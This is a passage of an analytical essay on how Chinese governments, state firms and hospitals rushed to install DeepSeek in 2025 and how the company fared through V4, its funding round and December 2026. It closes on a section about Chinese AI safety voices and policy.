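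When a complaint involved several departments, hotline staff in Liaoning province used to choose the right one to take charge about 85% of the time. With DeepSeek, the figure passed 95%, according to the hotline's technical head in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma Si, 2025). The task is well defined and the improvement is believable, but the people who ran the system also measured the results.

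Other governments had more ambitious plans. Beijing introduced an "AI civil servant" on 4 March to advise people registering businesses. In Guiyang, in the south-west, a city official said DeepSeek could help save lives by recommending first aid through the emergency dispatch system. Thome found no widespread reports of failures in these services by late March, but most were only a few weeks old.

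### Oil companies, a port and a carmaker

State companies moved as quickly as the cities. By 26 February, the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC, the chemicals group Sinochem and China Southern Power Grid had all added DeepSeek to their private AI systems, according to *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li Jiaying, 2025). The Global Times, citing the Economic Information Daily, reported that more than 20 of the central government's roughly 100 companies had done something similar.

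Some announcements are hard to reconcile with what R1 can do. Three weeks after the release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan, one of the world's busiest, said it was using DeepSeek at its gates to recognise and track cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 reads and writes only text, so other software must have handled the visual recognition. DeepSeek may have summarised the records or answered questions about them. In February the carmaker BYD also linked DeepSeek to its driver-assistance system, which Thome describes as "DeepSeek-supported" without specifying what the model did in the car. A property software firm in Zhuhai made the more ordinary claim that DeepSeek sped up the approval of contracts.

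Companies had good reasons to mention DeepSeek whether or not it was useful to them. It was the most famous technology in the country, and state firms were also responding to years of pressure from above. That pressure continued long after the excitement had faded. In January 2026 Pang Xiaogang, a senior official at the body that supervises central state firms, said that China would push those firms to advance AI+, according to Zhong's *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (2026). Two weeks later the head of the same body held a meeting on "deepening" the campaign, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

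### Hospitals

By February, close to 100 Chinese hospitals had announced that they would use AI models, including DeepSeek's, according to a media tally in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Wire China reported that at least 300 had started using DeepSeek by early March and that, by one count, more than 755 hospitals and clinics had installed it by May. Even that last figure is only about 2% of China's roughly 38,000 hospitals, though the share was close to half among the most prestigious.

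*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a paper by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, reports 58 separate DeepSeek installations in 48 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals, based on a search of the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts up to 28 June 2025. The first was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, on 10 February. Within a month there were 37 installations in 33 hospitals.

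Of the 58 installations, 35 (60%) were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 (40%) to recommend treatment or medicines, both riskier uses than paperwork. Half were for writing clinical records, and nearly half for arranging appointments. A single installation could have several purposes.

Jiang and colleagues looked for evidence that the hospitals had tested the model before installing it. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned a test, 13 gave a result, and none explained the method or described the cases. Five named a risk. Only one hospital reported giving a physician final responsibility for decisions.

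The hospitals that gave results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis. In published studies, DeepSeek scored between 62% and 89% when researchers compared its diagnoses with a known correct answer, and between 75.5% and 92.5% when experts rated them. For treatment, hospitals claimed 85% to 95%, while the studies found 64% to 87%. These ranges suggest that hospitals were too optimistic, but the comparison is rough because no study tested a system installed at one of these hospitals, half of the studies used 21 cases or fewer, and a hospital that adapts the model to one disease might do better. The results apply only to DeepSeek's models of early 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

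The timing is more damning than the percentages. Only two of the 27 studies appeared before April, by which time at least a third of the country's leading hospitals had installed the model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may have run unpublished tests, but the first installation came three weeks after R1's release, which left little time for thorough testing.

Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern lower down the system. In the two months after R1's release, they studied 20 of the top hospitals and ten others of varying rank. Nearly every hospital that gave details ran the model on its own premises, partly because of rules on patient data. The top hospitals tended to have the full R1, while eight of the ten others had only distilled versions. About 90% of routine medical tasks involve processing text, and they doubted whether these needed the most expensive hardware. They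 also credited DeepSeek with improving diagnostic accuracy, but their data came from hospitals' WeChat posts, which can't establish that. Their affiliations include a Beijing company that sells hospital AI.

Medical journals sometimes published hospitals' claims with little scrutiny. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, wrote of "transformative effects" such as a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. A hospital in Xuzhou told The Wire China that an automated system for phoning patients had cut seven hours of work to ten minutes, a 42-fold reduction. The two claims may well describe the same system. If so, the 40-fold figure measures time saved on phone calls and doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

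According to a consultant quoted by The Wire China, AI companies often give leading hospitals their services free so that they can cite them as clients when selling to smaller hospitals. A top hospital's announcement may therefore advertise the supplier as well as the hospital. Hospitals' plans were also sometimes more limited than their announcements suggested. A surgeon in Shenzhen said that an internal memo at her hospital described its coming use of DeepSeek as being for research.

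### "Too fast, too soon"

In April 2025 a group of medical researchers in China warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". The group included Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist and the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) summarises their argument.

Wong and his co-authors worried mainly that DeepSeek's errors are plausible. A doctor used to good answers may stop checking and accept a wrong diagnosis, while one who verifies everything, sometimes when a patient needs help quickly, may lose the time the model was supposed to save. They also questioned whether installing the model on site makes it safe. Doing so keeps data away from outside companies but leaves each hospital responsible for its own security, and many lack the systems and staff for that.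 Finally, they considered people who have a smartphone but no good doctor nearby, who can now get detailed medical advice from a chatbot with nobody to tell them when it is wrong.

Wong told The Wire China that China cannot do without medical AI, given its ageing population and shortage of rural doctors, but he feared that a few terrible accidents would destroy public trust and set the technology back "by years, if not a decade". A 2020 study in *The Lancet* found that as few as one in five village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. DeepSeek could make many mistakes and still improve care in villages, but hospitals in the big cities, which have far better doctors, installed it first.

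Caution was fairly common, although The Star called the *JAMA* article "a rare voice of caution". Some of it appeared in the state newspapers that were promoting the rush. The Global Times article that celebrated Meizhou's hotline also quoted Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that DeepSeek still lacked the common sense of experienced professionals. Wang's article for China Daily reported that the public had "mixed feelings". One Weibo user praised Futian's efficiency but expected civil servants to have to outperform their AI "colleagues". Wei Jianzhang, of a research institute in Shenzhen, raised concerns about data security and job losses.

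Li, Ruan and Wu gave the most detailed warning about government use. Thome attributes what appears to be the same text to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the three signed it as staff of Renmin Zhongke. They wrote that some local governments had spent heavily on equipment without getting the results they expected, and that the equipment might need replacing within months. In one kind of approval work, AI greatly shortened some steps, but the office had to add staff to check the output, and total costs rose. They also warned that a wrong answer about policy could mislead a resident, that sensitive files could leak, and that an office that relied on DeepSeek for everything might be unable to function when it broke down. They blamed part of the waste on officials chasing short-term political credit, which is blunt for a firm so close to the *People's Daily*.

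At the end of April, the cybersecurity executive Qi Xiangdong also argued at the Digital China Summit, a government-backed conference in Fuzhou, that as models improve, people will depend on them more. An attacker who secretly alters a model's data, or a careless employee who enters false information, could then influence decisions without anyone noticing, he warned, as reported in The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze*.

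Several of these critics had something to sell. Li, Ruan and Wu ended by recommending their company's customer-service system, which runs on DeepSeek. Qi chairs a firm that sells protection against the attacks he described. Wang Lei, who heads the AI company Beijing Wenge, said that deploying the model alone brings no real efficiency gains and that governments need a layer of software adapted to their work, which Beijing Wenge makes. Wong's group had no obvious commercial interest, and independent evidence from hospitals supports their criticism. But the vendors had also seen more installations than anyone else, and what other sellers told Erica Zhao agrees with Wang Lei's account.

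Some authorities acted on these dangers. In February Hunan province banned hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions. The day after Qi's speech, the internet regulator announced a three-month campaign whose targets included AI products that gave unauthorised medical advice or misleading investment tips. The warnings in this debate were about errors, leaks, waste and overreliance, and hardly at all about frontier risk.

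### What became of the machines

In July 2025 Zhao went back to the companies selling all-in-one machines and found that the boom was over. Enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day in March to just over ten a day from April. Large buyers had stopped ordering. The remaining customers were mostly universities, local firms and governments in smaller cities, with 200,000 to 400,000 yuan to spend. Of those she asked, only one leading manufacturer had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines.

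The early buyers wanted to own a machine more than they wanted to use it. Zhao's sources told her that customers cared only about "having or not having" one. Even the leading manufacturers sold software with just 10% to 20% of their machines, although staff would need software of this kind to do much with the model. Zhao compared the buyers to the man in a Chinese proverb who buys a pearl, keeps the box and returns the pearl. One state company in Guangdong published a 10,000-word tender for a machine without specifying the chip, which led an industry insider to conclude that nobody there had ever used one.

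A dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines knew of only one in real use. A trading company with hundreds of shops had installed its own model on it to answer customers. Each employee could now look after four or five shops instead of one or two, and the company expected to recover its costs the following year. Hospitals were harder to sell to. Several sellers gave demonstrations to hospital leaders who asked no questions and never called back.

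Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated Zhao's article and drew on it in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, whose title is his description of China's adoption of DeepSeek. He contrasted the 72 governments in Zhiding's count with the unused machines, and argued that state firms and local governments had bought DeepSeek as a formality. He pointed out that preparing a model for real work takes months of testing and a lot of local data, so announcements made within weeks should not be taken at face value.

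Ding is right about the announcements, but not all government use of DeepSeek depends on buying machines. He writes that governments generally buy all-in-one machines instead of using the model as a service, but Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Hohhot put R1 on shared government networks, where one installation can serve every department. Falling machine sales therefore don't show how often officials in those cities used it. Zhao's sources were also mostly salespeople in a collapsing market, who had reason to be gloomy, and the dealer may not have known what all his customers were doing. Orders would have slowed anyway once the keenest buyers had their machines.

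Even so, governments and state firms seem to have made most of their DeepSeek announcements in February and March 2025 for show, before they knew what to do with the model. The speed, the contests to be first and the missing software all suggest this. There was some real use, mainly for routine work such as drafting standard documents, searching files and sorting complaints. Use was probably greater in cities with a shared system than in offices that had bought a box. The balance between show and real use is harder to judge for hospitals, because Jiang and colleagues could show what leading hospitals installed and what they meant it for, but not how often doctors consulted it.

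Installing DeepSeek for show can lead to real use later, because the office already has a machine and trained staff. Zhao saw signs of this among the remaining customers, who asked for smaller models and came with actual tasks.

### The guidelines of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, after governments had already begun installing large models, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, jointly issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The agencies encouraged officials to use large models but tried to prevent wasteful spending on them. They did not recommend DeepSeek or any other supplier.

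The agencies listed 13 suitable tasks in four groups. The first was public services, such as answering questions and filling in forms. The second was "social governance", which included analysing surveillance footage, helping law enforcement officers and predicting market risks. The third was office work, which covered drafting, searching and distributing tasks. The fourth was decision support, where models could warn of disasters or assess policies. Most of the uses that cities had announced in February fit this list, so the agencies were accepting those uses but correcting how cities carried them out.

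The most important correction concerned which governments may set up their own systems. Provinces can run central systems and share them with the governments below. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the systems of the government above them and not set up their own. City districts rank at county level, and one of them, Longgang in Shenzhen, had its own R1 running several days before Shenzhen offered one to the whole city, which is the kind of duplication the agencies wanted to end.

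They also required models to play only a "supportive" role. Departments have to display warnings about a model's limits, label its output and review its answers to the public. They must keep state secrets, internal work secrets and other sensitive information out of unclassified models. For common tasks, they should choose only models that are proven in the market and registered with the internet regulator.

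In one passage, officials in Beijing wrote that departments should prevent "digital formalism" by not blindly pursuing technological leadership, building the same thing twice, building without review or forcing staff to use systems that don't help. The list reads like a description of the previous winter, which suggests the officials didn't think the rush was mostly real use. But they were also responding to a wider problem with government apps, and cited existing rules against "formalism at the fingertips", so the passage isn't a judgment on DeepSeek alone.

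It is unclear how much practice had changed by the end of 2026. The agencies called the guidelines a "basic reference" and set no penalties. A presentation on the website of the Fujian Department of Industry and Information Technology, apparently from mid-2026, repeats the four groups of tasks and calls for "safe, steady and orderly" deployment. This shows that the guidelines had reached provincial officials, but not that the officials followed them. Buyers had also become more careful by July 2025, three months before the guidelines, so fewer wasteful purchases afterwards would not prove that the rules had worked.

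The AI+ targets, however, give officials who must show 70% AI penetration by 2027 a strong reason to keep installing it. The quickest way to raise that figure is to count systems whether or not anyone uses them.

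## How the pride fared as later models appeared

After V3 and R1, Chinese users and investors had very high hopes for DeepSeek's next big model. DeepSeek updated its existing models during 2025 but did not release the next generation, V4, until 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. By then several Chinese rivals had models that were about as good. State media celebrated V4 mainly because it could run on Chinese chips, while many Chinese technology writers were disappointed.

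### Fifteen months of waiting

The most detailed account of the delay is by 36Kr reporter Zhou Xinyu. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translated parts of it. Zhou's sources said DeepSeek had been moving its training software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend and had also changed how it made decisions. In mid-2025 it had a fairly serious training failure. One insider said the company was then struggling to adapt to different chips, staff disagreed about the direction of training, and Liang had made demands that were hard to reconcile in practice.

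Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, so unfamiliar hardware can ruin a run. Using a finished model to answer questions, which engineers call inference, is much less risky on such hardware.

DeepSeek was also short of chips and money, and Zhou reported that it postponed work on generating images and other media as a result. Fan Jialai of The Paper, a Shanghai news site, found that core researchers had left DeepSeek for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai.

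Zhou's sources are anonymous, and DeepSeek has not published its own account of the delay. But it confirmed the chip shortage in a footnote to the V4 announcement, where it warned that it could serve only a limited number of requests to the larger version because it lacked high-end computing power.

### The rivals catch up

DeepSeek's competitors released models steadily during the wait. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), prepared by an AI researcher for a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of the most important open-weight models. DeepSeek appears three times between May 2024 and January 2025. The entries for the rest of 2025 are mostly from other Chinese companies, with Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, MiniMax-M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. For the first eight months of 2026, Lambert lists three more GLM models and Kimi K3, but not DeepSeek's V4.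 This is one researcher's selection, though he had no obvious reason to slight DeepSeek.

DeepSeek lost ground with ordinary users too. ByteDance's Doubao became the most downloaded chatbot in China, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public. ChinaTalk points out that R1 had given many Chinese people their first affordable access to a model near the frontier, because American companies restrict their services in mainland China. A year later they could choose among many domestic models, often built into apps they already used.

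### What DeepSeek released, and what it conceded

V4 came in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller, cheaper Flash version. Both could take in a million tokens at once, up from 128,000. DeepSeek again published the weights for anyone to use, and claimed the best results of any open-weight model.

DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 was roughly three to six months behind the best models. The gap felt larger to ChinaTalk's editors. Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning with that of American models released about half a year earlier. He thought V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 did about as well on most public tests and cost less than V4 Pro, although DeepSeek cut some of its prices by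 up to 90% within days.

McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, presented V4 as evidence that the existing ones work. His case is fairly strong here because much of it comes from DeepSeek's own admissions.

V4's most unusual feature was its support for Huawei's chips. Engineers usually write the lowest-level code for AI models in CUDA, which works only with Nvidia's hardware. DeepSeek wrote much of that code for V4 in TileLang, a language that can be compiled for chips from several makers. Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run both versions of V4.

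This support was for inference, and DeepSeek did not name the chips on which it had trained V4. ChinaTalk concluded that they were still Nvidia's and described DeepSeek as stuck with the older Hopper generation. American officials asserted that they included smuggled Blackwells, a newer generation that the United States bans from sale to China. The two accounts cannot both be fully right, but neither ChinaTalk nor the officials claimed that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Chinese chips.

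### Self-sufficiency and disappointment

On the day DeepSeek released V4, CGTN's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026) presented the model as a step towards an independent Chinese computing industry and a challenge to Nvidia. It repeated DeepSeek's claim that Pro matched leading closed models in several areas, but did not mention the gap of three to six months.

Shanghai's City News Service was more excited. Its article *DeepSeek, the Chinese Bolt From the Blue, Commands Global Stage* (2026) reported "another shockwave" and said V4 cemented China's position as the only country besides the United States with its own chips, cloud services and models. It admitted that V4 lagged behind the best American models. A customer it interviewed, who worked for a gaming company, mainly liked the low price. He had spent 0.56 yuan on managing his files, less than a tenth of what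 an American model had cost him.

In January 2025, state media relied heavily on American alarm to show R1's significance. V4 caused no comparable panic abroad, so they had to find more of its significance at home, in Huawei's chips. They had claimed after R1 that American sanctions had failed, but now they claimed that China was learning to manage without American chips, which makes sense as an achievement only if the sanctions hurt.

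Outside analysts were blunter. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that V4 had "landed flat" and was clearly behind the leading American models, without being obviously ahead of the best Chinese ones. But it described the work on domestic chips as a real advance, because DeepSeek had published methods that other Chinese laboratories could copy.

Several Chinese writers whom ChinaTalk translated were similarly unimpressed. BusinessAlert (知危) found V4 slower and less stable than hoped and doubted that it would play a leading role in real programming, but told readers that the price made it tolerable. The blogger Large Model Observer, who tried V4 on four software projects, was kinder. The blogger found that V4 got obscure programming details right and kept track of long files unusually well for a Chinese model, but sometimes missed requirements and produced plain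 designs. 36Kr declared a "post-DeepSeek era", but acknowledged that other Chinese laboratories had copied DeepSeek's openness, flat hierarchy and trust in young researchers.

Not everyone who admired the Huawei work saw it as a national triumph. The popular blogger Digital Life Kha'Zix called V4 a model designed for domestic chips "from top to bottom", but said this "really isn't some patriotic story". He thought a shortage of computing power had left DeepSeek with no good options.

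Some of the old affection for DeepSeek had survived. Shortly before V4 came out, Su Yang, who writes for Tencent's technology blog, published an essay called "The People Long for DeepSeek". He wanted the company to bring down the price of AI, which was rising as people used it for longer tasks. DeepSeek was still important to him, but in a later post he took pride in China's open-source companies as a whole and in the fact that no small group of firms dominated them.

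Most of these writers test models for a living, so their disappointment is good evidence that informed opinion had cooled. It is weaker evidence about the millions who had enjoyed the hashtags in 2025, many of whom may not have noticed V4. Nobody seems to have counted ordinary people's posts about V4 as researchers did for R1.

### Liang talks to investors

On 20 May 2026 Liang spent almost four hours talking to investors in a closed online meeting. In July a transcript spread through WeChat groups and became one of the few long records of his views since the Waves interviews.

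The authenticity of the record of Liang Wenfeng's closed-door meeting is fairly well supported. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for National Business Daily that one institutional investor in DeepSeek had verified it, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The business site Huxiu warned in *来自微信群的"梁文锋谈话实录"* (2026) that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it, without distinguishing the speakers, so names and numbers could be wrong. The main arguments are more reliable than the exact figures because Liang returned to them repeatedly.

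Liang told investors that DeepSeek worked only on the main path to AGI, and that products for consumers and businesses were by-products. After R1 made the company famous, it had not tried hard to keep its new users, and at one point had not even wanted to maintain the service for them. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds and the larger ones ahead to a watermelon. DeepSeek's next problem was continual learning, or how a model can keep learning after its developers have trained it. He expected that solving this would eventually let models develop their own successors.

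He called restraint (克制) a core strategy. He argued that AI would become so large a part of the economy that any company trying to keep all the profit would meet resistance and fail. DeepSeek therefore gave its models away and set prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. He admitted that higher prices would earn more, but said that outside firms running DeepSeek's models could not match its costs, which made the restraint less of a sacrifice.

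Liang attributed essentially every visible difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, to computing power. He said DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent 50 billion yuan, about what it was then raising. He added that no Chinese company had come close to the point at which people in Silicon Valley worried that making models larger had stopped helping.

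Liang's explanation differs sharply from the claim that export controls had failed. He was seeking money from his audience, though, and a shortage of equipment is a convenient explanation because money can help fix it. The training failure and disagreements Zhou described would have been harder to explain to investors. Still, Liang's account is consistent with what he told Waves in 2024, when he needed no investors, and with DeepSeek's warning about V4 Pro.

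He was not very nationalistic about the future either. He thought China's most likely role in AI was to produce the most at the lowest price, as it does in other industries. He also said too many Chinese companies were building large models, and that two big firms and two small ones might be enough.

The transcript went viral. Feng (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post that it appealed to readers in a culture that values humility and long-term ambition. People had reacted similarly to the fake letter in which "Liang" modestly claimed to have added a few screws. Three months after V4 disappointed the specialists, people could still admire DeepSeek's founder for his character.

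### The first outside money

In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but by April 2026 the company needed money to pay for larger models and keep its staff. According to Zhou's sources, Liang had earlier discussed an exclusive investment with the head of a large company, but refused to give up a 20% stake.

The funding round that closed in June raised about 50 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Liang put in around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else. Tencent, the largest outside investor, contributed about 10 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026). China's state semiconductor fund did not lead the round, although people had expected it to.

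Investors valued DeepSeek well above Moonshot ($30 billion) and MiniMax (about $18 billion), but below Zhipu, which had a stock market value of $95 billion. In September 刘 relayed reports that DeepSeek was seeking another 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan and preparing to list in Shanghai. The company had not commented on either.

The new money did not obviously change DeepSeek's direction, because Liang kept control. But it gave him a partner, Tencent, with an enormous number of users. When DeepSeek released its next model, Tencent built it into its tools for office workers and programmers.

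### Where DeepSeek stands in December 2026

That model, V4.1 Flash, came out on 10 September 2026. It had 552 billion parameters but used only a small fraction of them for each token, which made it cheap to run. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it outperformed the much larger V4 Pro. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reported that the company also claimed better results than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several tests of programming, cybersecurity and automation. It trailed the best American models on a test of graduate-level science. Franzen (2026) wrote for VentureBeat that early outside tests supported DeepSeek's claim that the model was good value more clearly than any claim that it was the most intelligent.

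DeepSeek had also promised a larger V4.1 Pro. In early November the technology site 快科技 reported that a limited trial had apparently begun, and that the new version ranked first among Chinese models in one developer's private test. One person's test of 50 tasks is weak evidence that DeepSeek had returned to the top.

On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with public weights on an index that combines many tests, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka also measured how long before each model's release a public American or other closed model had first reached the same score. The gap was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

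On this measure, R1, which so many Chinese people celebrated as proof of catching up, was about twice as far behind as Moonshot's model was 22 months later. R1's fame owed much to its low price, the surprise it caused and the fall in American shares, none of which a later model could easily repeat. R1 was also less useful than its successors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn American companies billions. The claim about R1 is too strong, because some Chinese cities used it for routine office work.

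DeepSeek has a better claim to lead in the use of Chinese chips. On 1 December it published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. Shares in companies linked to Huawei's computing business jumped the next day. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that a commentator told the Global Times this was what "training Chinese models on Chinese chips" looked like in practice.

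The software is for inference, however, so it isn't evidence about training. TechNode noted in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that the software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Feng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, that engineers had used Huawei's chips to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

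### Did being a national champion slow DeepSeek down?

ChinaTalk's editors argue that DeepSeek, more than any other laboratory, had to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while its rivals used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. They think DeepSeek lost money and staff as a result, and that this pressure "probably led to a failed training run" that delayed V4 by months.

Something particular to DeepSeek, rather than the general chip shortage, must have made it fall behind other Chinese companies. The same export controls applied to all of them, yet Moonshot and Zhipu released one strong model after another while DeepSeek was stuck. The move to Huawei's chips is a good candidate because Zhou's insider said it coincided with the failure. McGuire also wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly optimised V4 for Huawei at Beijing's direction.

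But the evidence that officials pushed DeepSeek into the move is thin. McGuire did not identify who reported the direction, which concerned inference, while the failure was in training. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to work with Huawei. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the relationship as a trade between DeepSeek, which could not buy enough computing power, and Huawei, which had no leading laboratory to show that its chips worked. They mention both outside and internal pressure to build an all-Chinese system. And if American officials are right that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, its status did not stop it from taking the same shortcut as its rivals.

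Liang's own decisions probably mattered at least as much. He declined to turn R1's millions of users into a business or to accept a large company's terms, which left DeepSeek with less money for chips and salaries. ChinaTalk counts this as part of the same story, but Liang had already told Waves in 2024 that he cared more about research than products. Fame may have made his researchers more attractive to recruiters, but the makers of R1 would have drawn that interest even without recognition from Beijing.

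DeepSeek's status as a national champion may therefore have contributed to the delay, mainly by making Huawei's chips harder to refuse, but nobody outside the company can say how many months it added. Some of that time may also have gone into work of lasting value. By December 2026, DeepSeek could serve a large number of users on hardware that Washington cannot take away, and it had given the software to its competitors.

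## Whether the pride narrowed the space for Chinese safety voices

DeepSeek became a source of national pride by building a powerful model and giving it away. The best-known Chinese scientists who had warned before R1 that powerful models may escape human control, or that giving them away is dangerous, kept saying so afterward, even though they could easily seem to be spoiling the celebration. By 2026 Xi Jinping was using some of their language. It is much less clear that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, became more careful.

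### Insiders with a warning

Most prominent Chinese voices on frontier risk work inside the state system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiled four of them. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated."

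Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's centre for international security. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Zhou Bowen and Concordia AI also matter for what followed. Zhou directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and both builds models and tests them for dangerous abilities. He argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to ability. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, brings Chinese and foreign experts together and publishes a detailed English-language newsletter on Chinese safety work. It takes part in much of what it covers, so it has some interest in showing that the field is active,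 but it is often frank about how little anyone has put into practice.

These people can speak because they have standing. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national ones. Scientists therefore work through advisory committees, technical standards, official conferences and press articles. They can tell the government that its plans need better safeguards, but they can hardly campaign against the plans. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's wish to use AI as a source of national strength seriously constrains both companies and scientists. Those constraints existed before R1, so the question is whether the pride tightened them.

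### Two predictions

If pride made caution look unpatriotic, several things should have happened after January 2025:

- Scientists who had warned about loss of control would have fallen silent or softened their language.
- Conferences would have held fewer sessions on safety.
- Companies, and DeepSeek above all, would have backed away from earlier promises.
- Officials would have dropped safety from the kinds of document that used to mention it.

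The Carnegie Endowment's theory that the Party tightens control when it feels strong suggests the opposite. If the theory is right, R1 should have led to more binding rules, closer supervision of the leading laboratories and more official talk of risk. But when the Party last felt strong, between 2020 and 2022, its regulators concentrated on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which threatened its hold on information. More regulation of that kind would do little about frontier risk. Carnegie also thinks companies that were once largely free to set their own frontier safety policies may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unwritten expectations. A confident government could therefore regulate AI more heavily and still leave less room for independent judgement about safety.

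### Plans from 2024

Several of the developments that seem to refute the first prediction began before anyone celebrated DeepSeek. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The leaders listed this among public-safety concerns such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms, which shows how broad *anquan* is. But according to Singer and colleagues, a senior official from Jiangsu province interpreted the goal in the *People's Daily* as including research on "frontier safety technology".

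Several groups were soon competing to become China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks introduced itself as the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. The announcement came two weeks after DeepSeek's app topped the American download chart, but the association's founders had been preparing for months.

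The companies' safety promises also came before R1. On 24 December 2024, four weeks before its release, 17 Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei endorsed AI Safety Commitments (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). They agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Carnegie counts 16 companies and dates the promises to around R1's release, which makes them look like part of the period that followed it. The totals probably differ because of Zhipu, which had already signed a similar international pledge in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek had joined 16 other companies and that 16 of the signatories were new to such promises.

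Companies that signed in Seoul had agreed to define levels of risk they would not cross and to plan what to do if a model reached them. The Chinese text put less weight on such red lines and more on data security, and it included a clause on open-source models. Singer suggests that a government trying to revive its economy did not want to seem to be overregulating again. If so, the desire for growth was weakening safety promises while Chinese companies still thought they were behind.

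On 25 February 2025 the government published a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the one from 2005. It lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo meeting on public security, Xi described AI safety as a critical part of national security. Concordia AI connects both events with the Third Plenum. Officials don't normally rewrite a twenty-year-old emergency plan in a month, so DeepSeek's success can't have had much to do with adding the AI clause, but officials did leave the clause in while the country was celebrating.

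### An omission, a missing law and a low ranking

The Government Work Report that Li Qiang presented in March 2025, near the height of the rush to install DeepSeek, did not address AI safety, but this is weak evidence that excitement had crowded out caution. Concordia AI found the signals from that year's legislative meetings similar to the previous year's and was not surprised by the omission, because the meetings are mostly about the economy. Chen Changsheng, who helped lead the drafting, told journalists that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety". The state planning agency's own report to the legislature mentioned, for the first time, building safety and ethics into AI research.

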